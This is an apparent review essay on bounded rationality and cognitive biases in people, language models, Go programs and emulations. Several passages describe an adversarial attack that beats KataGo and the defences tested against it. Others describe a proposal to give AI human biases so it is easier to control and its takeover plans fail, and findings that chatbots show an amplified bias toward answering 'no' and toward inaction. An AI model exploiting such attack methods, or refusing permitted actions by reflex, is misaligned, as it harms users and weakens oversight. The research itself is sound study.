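A wedding planner's problem shows why. She has to seat 50 guests at two tables, red and blue, and has a list of rules such as "Ann sits at red, or Bob sits at blue, or Carl sits at red". A programmer can turn this into a network as follows:

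1. Each guest is a coin flip between red and blue.
2. Each rule is a fact that is true if the flips satisfy it.
3. A final fact is true if every rule is true.

The probability of the final fact is the share of all possible seating plans that obey every rule, so it is above zero exactly when an acceptable plan exists. Anyone who could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore quickly tell the planner whether such a plan exists. Checking every plan would mean going through 2⁵⁰, about a thousand trillion.

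Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probability of one fact given that others are true, to within any fixed margin smaller than a half, is NP-hard. In the wedding example, a computer could try random seating plans and soon find that few are acceptable. But to estimate how often Ann sits at the red table in the acceptable plans, it would have to find some of them.

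These results concern the hardest cases, and they matter in practice only if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Many useful networks are easy to calculate with, but an agent that has to deal with whatever situations arise can't count on getting only easy ones. It will sometimes have to approximate, whether it runs on a computer or a brain. The theorems don't specify which approximations an agent should use, so they give no reason to expect a machine to make the same mistakes as a person.

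### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) concludes that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for artificial agents. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected value, given what it had observed so far. Working out that action takes time, so such an agent can exist only in trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

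They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which applies to programs instead of actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the average value that a program l achieves when it runs on a machine M in a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = the l that maximises V(l, M, E),

where l can be any program that M is able to run. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules.

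In one example, an agent can choose among three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent must act within six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure and makes some mistakes that the seven-second one would avoid. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds, so the best program would use it and make different mistakes.

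Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that it can reconcile people's most impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time, information and computation. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, expresses it as choosing the computation c that maximises

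(expected value of the action that looks best after c) − (cost of c).

If human biases result from this trade-off, an agent that needs less time and effort to think should be less prone to them. But a theorist who is free to assume any amount of time and effort for thinking can make almost any shortcut look optimal. A good test therefore has to change how much time or effort thinking takes and see whether people's behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

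### Anchoring

In an experiment published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

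Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) modelled this as a search that stops early. The mind starts from the anchor and makes a chain of guesses, each a random variation on the one before, which gradually moves towards the plausible answers. The guesses become reasonably accurate long before they stop depending on the starting point. If thinking is slow and time is valuable, the best strategy may be to stop while the guesses are still biased towards the anchor. According to *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, a model of this kind accounts for ten findings about anchoring.

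A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Suppose an estimate starts 20 units away from the right answer and each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. After n steps, the error is 20 × 0.8ⁿ. If each unit of error costs 1 and each step costs k, the total cost is

20 × 0.8ⁿ + kn.

Another step is worth taking as long as the error it removes is worth more than k. Treating n as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives

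remaining error = k/0.223,

where 0.223 is −ln 0.8. If a step costs 0.5, the best policy is to take about 10 steps and accept an error of about 2.2. If a step costs 0.0005, it is to take about 41 steps and accept an error of about 0.002.

Suppose the right answer is 50. With a high penalty per step, someone who starts at 70 ends near 52.2, and someone who starts at 30 ends near 47.8. They have the same knowledge and reason as well as their limits allow, so the 4.4-unit gap comes entirely from their anchors. With a low penalty, the gap would be about 0.004. If the penalty were more than 4 per step, even the first step would not be worth taking, and both people should report their anchors.

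In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that, as predicted, people adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or been given it. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy against effort, but it doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Another theory is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If this is the main cause of anchoring, extra thinking would help less, because it would draw on the same one-sided selection of facts.

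The model also suggests a difference between the two kinds of artificial mind, although nobody can yet test this inference. The designer of an agent built from scratch could set its stopping rule to suit the resources each step actually uses on its hardware. A sped-up emulation might keep a rule that suited the slow, resource-intensive steps of the original brain. It would then stop after about 10 steps with an error of about 2.2, even if 31 more steps would use almost no resources.

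The emulation might learn to think for longer, since people change how much they adjust when the time or effort required changes. But running faster would not make a step feel shorter or less tiring to the emulation, so it would have to learn from a clock that each step takes less time, and think for longer for that reason.

### Machines have different limits

Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits: people have little time to learn, a fixed amount of computing power, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. Machines need not have the same limits. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, whereas the language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that many.

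Limited computing power also leads people to solve problems by setting intermediate goals, such as completing one side of a Rubik's cube. Computer calculations have shown that the cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50, because people can learn these methods from a short booklet. Similarly, experts have found the play of some Go programs alien because the programs choose moves for a small expected advantage many turns later, and people can't see an intermediate goal behind them.

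Griffiths expects agents with different limits to have a different kind of intelligence, which suggests that they will also make different mistakes. The horizon effect in traditional chess programs is an example. A program that searches only a certain number of moves ahead may sacrifice a pawn to delay the loss of its queen by a move or two. The delay pushes the loss beyond the range of the search, so the program evaluates the position as if the sacrifice had saved the queen. This systematic error comes directly from limited computation, but it is not one of the familiar human biases.

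Some machines do face limits much like people's. Griffiths's example is a space probe that has little power, must act without waiting for instructions from Earth, and can send back only a little data. It might well use shortcuts like those people use. If limits of time and computation cause anchoring, the probe could anchor on its first estimate even though it did not evolve.

Removing human limits could also have drawbacks. *Less is More* (2025) treats the brain's limited capacity as a design principle that favours simple, economical solutions, in contrast to the heavy resource needs of large language models. A machine with no reason to economise might never look for solutions short enough to fit in a booklet, and so could be less able to explain its methods to people.

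### Learning requires assumptions

An agent still has to generalise, however much computing power it has. Suppose an agent has eaten five safe mushrooms and must predict whether each of the next three will be safe. There are eight possible patterns of safe and poisonous. Whatever the agent predicts, it will get all three mushrooms right in one pattern, two right in three patterns, one right in three patterns, and none right in one pattern, for an average of 1.5 out of 3. If all eight patterns were equally likely, no method of learning could do better on average than tossing a coin.

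An agent can learn from experience only if it treats some patterns as more likely than others. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. An agent might assume, for example, that mushrooms which look alike are equally safe, which works well until it meets a poisonous species that resembles an edible one.

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything, apart from the data, that influences what a learner concludes. Griffiths explains that a learner with little data needs inductive biases that favour the right answer. For example, a newborn gazelle can run soon after birth, whereas a robot that learns to move by trial and error may need a lot of practice. Sotala also accepts that a mind without suitable predispositions could not narrow down the possibilities.

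An inductive bias is not necessarily a cognitive bias. An agent that expects similar mushrooms to be equally safe may be reasoning well, even if one of them poisons it. If it kept that assumption after many such poisonings, it would violate a reasonable standard for learning from evidence. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore show that every learner can be systematically wrong in some possible world, but not that every learner is irrational or must share human assumptions.

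Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), go further and argue that biased minds can make better predictions than unbiased ones. They use "bias" in its statistical sense, meaning the difference between a method's average estimate and the truth. A method's expected squared error, leaving aside noise in the outcome itself, is

bias² + variance,

where the variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample of data to another. A simple method may have more bias but so much less variance that it makes smaller errors overall.

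For example, suppose a diner wants to know how good a new restaurant is on a ten-point scale. Individual reviews vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 2. The diner could average the reviews, which gives an estimate with no statistical bias, or take the midpoint between that average and 6, the typical score for restaurants in the city. The table shows the expected squared error of each method.

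| Number of reviews | True quality | Average of the reviews | Midpoint between the average and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 | 4.01 |

With two reviews, the biased method is much better for a fairly ordinary restaurant and much worse for an outstanding one. With a hundred reviews, it is worse for both. A well-designed agent would give the typical score less weight as reviews came in, but it would still be right to lean towards 6 with only two reviews.

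Gigerenzer's best-known evidence concerns a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two German cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether one is the national capital, and moves to the next clue only if the first doesn't settle the matter. In a 1999 comparison across 20 data sets, Jean Czerlinski and colleagues tested the rule against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that combines all the clues. Regression was more accurate on the cases the researchers had used to fit both methods (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases (71% against 68%).

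So removing every simplification from an agent could make it worse. But the advantage of take-the-best was small, and it came from settings with limited data. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument also supports only shortcuts that suit the environment. It gives a designer no reason to make an agent's choice depend on whether a problem describes outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

Metalearning may let an agent learn its assumptions, so that a designer does not have to choose them by hand. As Griffiths describes it, an inner process learns individual tasks while an outer process adjusts the learner's starting point so that it learns new tasks quickly. He compares the outer process to evolution and the inner one to learning within a lifetime. An agent that learned its assumptions this way from tasks taken from human life might share some human assumptions, even though nobody had copied a brain.

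### Giving machines human limits on purpose

Trazzi and Yampolskiy want designers to deliberately give an artificial agent human limits, because an agent no more capable than a person should be easier to control. They would limit its storage to ten gigabytes, less than the compressed text of the English Wikipedia. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory. Like a person, it would take longer to choose when it had more options.

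They also list 14 cognitive biases that might make the agent safer. Status quo bias would make it prefer to leave things as they are. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use, would discourage it from turning ordinary tools into weapons. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long a project will take, would spoil its plans for a takeover.

The proposal assumes that an artificial general intelligence would not have these limits unless somebody added them. Adding them accurately would be difficult. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that completely specifying human cognitive limits would be at least as hard as building a machine that could pass any Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by questioning them. They acknowledge that some of the biases could cause irrational behaviour, and that an agent so heavily constrained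 might not be generally intelligent.

The biases could also do harm in the situations where they are supposed to help. An agent with the planning fallacy might start a dangerous project because it underestimated the difficulties. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that confirmation bias would lead an agent to keep finding reasons to help people, but this works only if the agent already believes that it should. If it began with the opposite belief, the same bias would make that belief harder to correct.

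## What current AI systems show about biases and where they come from

Language models have picked up several human biases without anyone intending it, whereas Trazzi and Yampolskiy would have to add such biases to a machine on purpose. To measure these biases, researchers take questions that psychologists wrote for people, ask a model each one many times, and compare its answers with those of human participants.

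### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 such questions to 12 models released in 2023 and 2024, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Six of the questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and the other ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the certain option leaves the person $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Most people take the certain gain in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues call this pattern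 human-like, and they call choosing the certain option both times rational. They class gambling both times as "other", though it is just as consistent as choosing the certain option both times.

On preference questions, the newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On belief questions, the newer and larger models were instead more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

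The results on beliefs were less encouraging in a forecasting task. The models saw a chart of 40 values from a random series in which each value's distance from the average is a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance, plus noise. If the fraction is 0.2, a value 50 above average should lead to a forecast 10 above average. People typically expect too much of the 50 to persist, and so did the small models. The large models forecast the next value about correctly but made the same error as people when forecasting five steps ahead. The large models also did worse when the prompt explained how the series worked, whereas this explanation makes no difference to people's performance.

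Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more humanlike preferences because companies train them on people's ratings, and more accurate beliefs because they have more data and computing power. Memorised text might also explain both trends, since the prompts used the psychologists' original questions. Books that discuss these questions usually give the right answer to a probability puzzle, but for a choice between gambles they report what most people chose. A larger model that had memorised more of this text could look more rational on the probability puzzles and more human on the gambles.

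The best remedy tested was a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, or a summary of research on human biases, did not help.

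### Moral dilemmas

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

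A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that most models, unlike the human participants, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. Both biases appeared again in a third study, in which Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and tested another 491 people.

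Other models lean towards action. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley. GPT-4o said yes in 41.5% of its answers, and o1-mini, which reasons before answering, in 99.2%. When the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o said yes in 0% of its answers and o1-mini in 40.1%. Philosophers disagree about the right answers, so the higher figures don't show that o1-mini is less biased. "Yes" meant acting in both questions, so the figures can't separate a view about the dilemma from a tendency to say yes.

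### Models that reason before answering

In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If human biases come from hasty thinking, these steps might reduce similar biases in models.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. The benchmark was an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation with the benchmark's choices was at least 0.86 for the leading reasoning models, less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for the people. Either reversing the order of the options or describing gains as losses barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational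 models, which were more sensitive than people to gain and loss wording.

Ge and colleagues also compared openly available models with different training, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference. This makes sense for gambles, because a model that calculates the average payoffs will find that two descriptions of the same gamble match. But the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably exaggerated how far people departed from the benchmark. The benchmark also counts even consistent caution as a departure.

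All the models resembled the benchmark less when they were given a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, and the conversational models changed most. Part of such a change can be reasonable. For example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might pay out 15 times in a list of 20, and a reader of the list should estimate the chance as closer to 75%.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reached a much less encouraging result with problems from management. He put 30 problems covering six biases to seven models, in 12,350 trials. Each problem had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model answered on a numbered scale with n options. The bias score is

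(average answer to the triggering version − average answer to the neutral version) / (n − 1),

with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift in the usual human direction. If an irrelevant number moves the average answer from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, for example, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16.

That is very close to the average score for anchoring (0.163), which was positive in all seven models. Framing averaged −0.336, so the wording affected the models' answers, but in the opposite direction from how it affects people's. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 further from zero than those of comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning also did not reliably bring any model's scores closer to zero.

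Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the disagreement is unlikely to come only from the choice of models. The difference in tasks probably matters more. A model can use arithmetic to show that two gambles are the same, but not to determine how much of a budget a manager should allocate, so an irrelevant number can influence the budget answer more.

Kraishan tested only five problems for each bias, and his models reasoned only briefly. The Claude model averaged at most 620 tokens of reasoning, though it was allowed 8,192. Still, if these models anchored because they stopped adjusting too early, as people do in Lieder and Griffiths's account, extra reasoning should have reduced anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the problem before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five problems, although this too could be due to chance.

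Kraishan suggests that training may have overcorrected some human biases. Loss aversion had the most negative average score, −0.586, but he notes that an agent maximising average payoff would show the same reversal on those problems. The score may therefore reflect a consistent attitude to risk.

### Errors with little human counterpart

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models did not hold up.

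People's survey answers also depend on the order and wording of the options, so the difference between people and models is partly one of degree. But the effects in some models are very large. Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, using 20 moral dilemmas, for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, to separate the effect of the word from that of its position.

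When Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to dilemmas with its reasoning switched off, its apparent reluctance to approve came almost entirely from the wording and order of the answers. When "yes" came first, the model supported the course of action with the better balance of costs and benefits 91 percentage points less often if support required the answer "yes" than if it required "no". When "no" came first, the gap was about 49 points. Half the sum of these gaps, 70 points, measures the bias toward the word "no", and half the difference, 21 points, measures the bias toward the second answer.

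GPT-5.6-Luna had the reverse problem. It looked nearly unbiased with yes-or-no answers, scoring −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer. It tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it.

Reasoning removed much of Sonnet 4.5's bias and reduced Luna's pull from 0.42 to 0.22, but it did not help every model in the same way. Asking for a decision in ordinary prose worked better. Two other models read the prose and recorded which course it favoured. They agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions they recorded largely matched the first model's ratings of each course. So a model can have a fairly stable judgement about a dilemma but fail to express it in a one-word answer.

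Earlier messages in a conversation can also sway a model's later judgements. *AMEL* (2026) found this effect in 10 of 12 models. It was usually weaker in larger models, but none was immune.

### Where the biases come from

A language model could acquire a bias during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or during fine-tuning, when it is trained further on example instructions and answers and often on people's ratings. The bias could also result from the architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts.

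Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, repeated each combination three times with different random settings, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. If fine-tuning creates the biases, models with the same instruction data should have similar scores, whereas if pretraining does, the scores should depend on the original model.

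The table shows the average distance between profiles when the models are grouped in different ways.

| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models that shared a pretrained original resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, though the resemblance was loose in both cases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the usual fine-tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. When the two models swapped instruction data, most versions of each still moved in the same direction as before.

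These scores also show that the bias was nearly absent before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning brings out. Their experiment can't show whether the tendency comes from human text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are much more alike, so architecture is probably not the whole explanation.

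Cheung and colleagues attribute the biases more to fine-tuning. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed the moral biases they reported, but the pretrained version did not. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, they suggest that the yes–no bias may come from companies' efforts to make models behave as the companies and their users think a chatbot should. Raters who prefer cautious answers could unintentionally teach a model to say "no".

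The two results are compatible. In both, a bias was weak or absent after pretraining and appeared after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues swapped only sets of instructions and answers, so they did not test the effect of training on people's ratings.

Architecture may partly explain the effects of order. Most language models process a prompt in one direction, so what the network computes about the second option can depend on the first, but not the other way round. Two options that deserve equal treatment therefore go through different calculations, and training has to make the results match. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces cognitive biases to both training and architecture, and warns that biases reduced in one setting often return in another.

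### Having a bias and reproducing one

A language model might give a biased answer because the prompt resembles a passage about a biased person, much as an actor playing a gambler bets recklessly on stage but may be careful with money at home. The answer is biased whether or not the model is imitating such a passage. But if the model is only reproducing a familiar passage, its answers should change when the problem looks unfamiliar.

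Psychologists' classic problems are poor tests of where a model's biases come from. The disease problem has appeared in many books and articles since 1981, so a model that gives the typical human answers might be recalling them. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new gambles similar to the classic ones. Huang kept almost all of his published dilemmas word for word and accepts that the models may have seen them in training. Kraishan took his problems from the 30,000 tests, in various settings, that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues generated for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025). Anchoring appeared in these less familiar problems, which suggests that it isn't just a memory of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The human framing effect did not appear, so it is reasonable to suspect that models which show it on the disease problem are partly repeating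 what they have read.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks researchers are too quick to find biases in both people and language models. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), he defends the models in three cases, one of which is anchoring in computer code. Such a defence could be that a programmer who includes half a function in a prompt usually wants the model to build on it, so a model that stays close to that code may be doing what the programmer wants. Thorstad accepts that a 2023 study found a real framing effect in language models on the disease problem, and he considers the effect undesirable.

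*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* questions whether engineers should try to remove these biases at all, since many mental shortcuts serve people well. Rules like Gigerenzer's take-the-best may be worth keeping, but it's hard to think of a use for a preference for the second option on a list.

### How superhuman Go programs lose

Agents trained by self-play show more clearly what happens without human examples. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned almost entirely from games against itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack that beat it in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level.

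In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. The attacking program is otherwise a weak player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

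The attackers found the strategy by training their program against a fixed copy of KataGo, rewarding it only for beating that opponent. KataGo had rarely met such positions, because good players seldom create them and an agent that learns from its own games gets little practice against strategies it never tries. KataGo systematically misjudges rings, which is clearly a mistake if the goal is to win. It did not learn this error from people, and most experienced human players would notice the danger.

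In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack. The first, which KataGo's developers had already used, was to train the program on positions from the attack. The second was repeated rounds of training in which attacker and defender each learned to beat the other. The third was a Go program with a different architecture, which the researchers built partly because the original type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, might have failed to track stones arranged in a loop.

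The first two defences worked fairly well against the old attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the updated KataGo, 81% against the program trained in repeated rounds, and 78% against the one with the new architecture. Many of the new attacks also involved rings. Changing the architecture was evidently not enough, and each defence protected the program mainly against attacks it had seen in training.

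### Models trained to imitate people

Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues built in 2025 to behave like participants in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about ten million choices from 160 experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did.

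Predicting a participant's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task, because the earlier choices reveal a lot about the participant. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues argued in 2025 that when Centaur generates all the choices itself, its behaviour differs systematically from people's. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose a particular option. In some of these tasks, Centaur still tended to give the answers people had given under the original instructions, as if it had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the task.

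When Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's limits, it could repeat as many as 256 digits, well beyond the human span of about seven. They also got it to report a reaction time of one millisecond, far faster than any person could react. Centaur had learned to reproduce many human choices, but it lacked the human memory and nervous system behind them, which a faithful emulation would have.

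A model trained to imitate people can also avoid biases that people don't have. PsyPost reports that Centaur, like the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, did not show the biases that Cheung and colleagues found in the chatbot version. But Centaur was notably worse than leading general models at economics contest questions in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests on behavioural science.

A digital twin is a model that imitates one particular person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The twins predicted the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

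A larger test in 2025 was less favourable. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's answers to about 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. *BehaviorBench* found a similar lack of variety in leading models, with a spread 0.53 times the human figure for Claude Opus 5 and 0.70 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

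On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, these twins behave more like a typical human being (level 4) than like one particular person (level 5), though they are not emulations. The training data contains many examples of widely shared biases, but an individual's quirks may never have come up in the interview.

Two people can also give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one person, like the learner described earlier, learns from good surprises at a rate of 0.3 and from bad ones at 0.1. Another learns at rates of 0.6 and 0.2. After long experience of a symbol that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, both value it at 0.75 on average. A twin built from their answers to "What is this symbol worth?" would be the same for both people. If the symbol then stops giving rewards, ten trials later the first person values it at about 0.26 and the second at about 0.08.

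A trial-by-trial record of their choices could reveal the difference, and a twin trained on that record might copy the bias very well. But this requires the modeller to have observed the right behaviour, whereas a faithful emulation would copy both learning rates even if nobody had watched either person learn.

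## Rational decision-making in emulations and in artificial agents

An agent can be rational in one way and irrational in another. A gambler who believes that 17 is his lucky number may bet on it consistently and still lose his savings. Bini and colleagues follow most economists in dividing rationality into rational preferences and rational beliefs, but four narrower standards are easier to test. An agent's preferences are coherent if its choices don't contradict one another. Its beliefs are calibrated if, for example, events it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It updates correctly if new evidence changes its beliefs by the right amount. It succeeds if it achieves its goals.

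A faithful emulation should meet each standard about as well as its original does.

### What coherent preferences require

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for coherent choice:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
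- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, as long as the other 75% leads to the same result in both cases.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility. The axioms do not restrict what the agent may want.

People often violate independence. In a 1979 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so no set of utilities fits both majority choices.

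The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with A. It gives a trader A and $1 for C, then C and $1 for B, then B and $1 for A. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Real agents can notice the cycle and refuse to trade. An agent that foresees the whole cycle can turn down the first swap. Refusing protects its money but leaves it with one of the three options while it prefers another. An agent also needs memory to notice the cycle. If a trader could restore an emulation to the same saved state after every swap, the emulation would never discover that it had been through the cycle before. A language model that starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones has the same weakness.

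### Consistency in people and in language models

In 1969, Amos Tversky looked for preference cycles using five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Some people ignored the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles and chose the larger prize. When they compared the two ends of the range, they chose the better chance of winning, which completed a cycle. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most data of this kind also fit people whose preferences are transitive at any given moment but change over time. Experimenters can't cleanly separate these explanations in a living person, but they could ask an emulation about every pair of gambles from the same saved state.

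Economists measure consistency with budget choices. Suppose a participant has $10 to divide between a red and a blue account, and knows that the experimenter will flip a coin to choose which one to pay out. In the first round, each dollar in the red account costs $1 and each dollar in the blue account costs $2. The participant buys 2 red and 4 blue. In the second round the prices are reversed, and the participant buys 4 red and 2 blue. Each time, the participant could have bought the other combination for $8, so the two choices contradict each other. The consistency score is the largest fraction of the budgets at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.8 here. A perfectly consistent participant scores 1.

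In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 25 choices like these to 1,182 Dutch adults, whose average score was 0.88. People who scored one standard deviation higher tended to have 15–19% more household wealth, even compared with people of similar income and education. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo budget choices about risk, time, sharing money and food. It averaged more than 0.99 in all four areas, higher than the people in the same study. Its scores fell when the researchers described the choices in less usual terms.

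The model is now obsolete, and the test also fails to detect some bad decisions. A participant who always puts everything in the red account gets a perfect score, even in rounds where red costs twice as much as blue. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so in those rounds the participant gives up half the possible winnings.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested coherence over a much wider range of outcomes. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then modelled the utility of each outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

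Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles.

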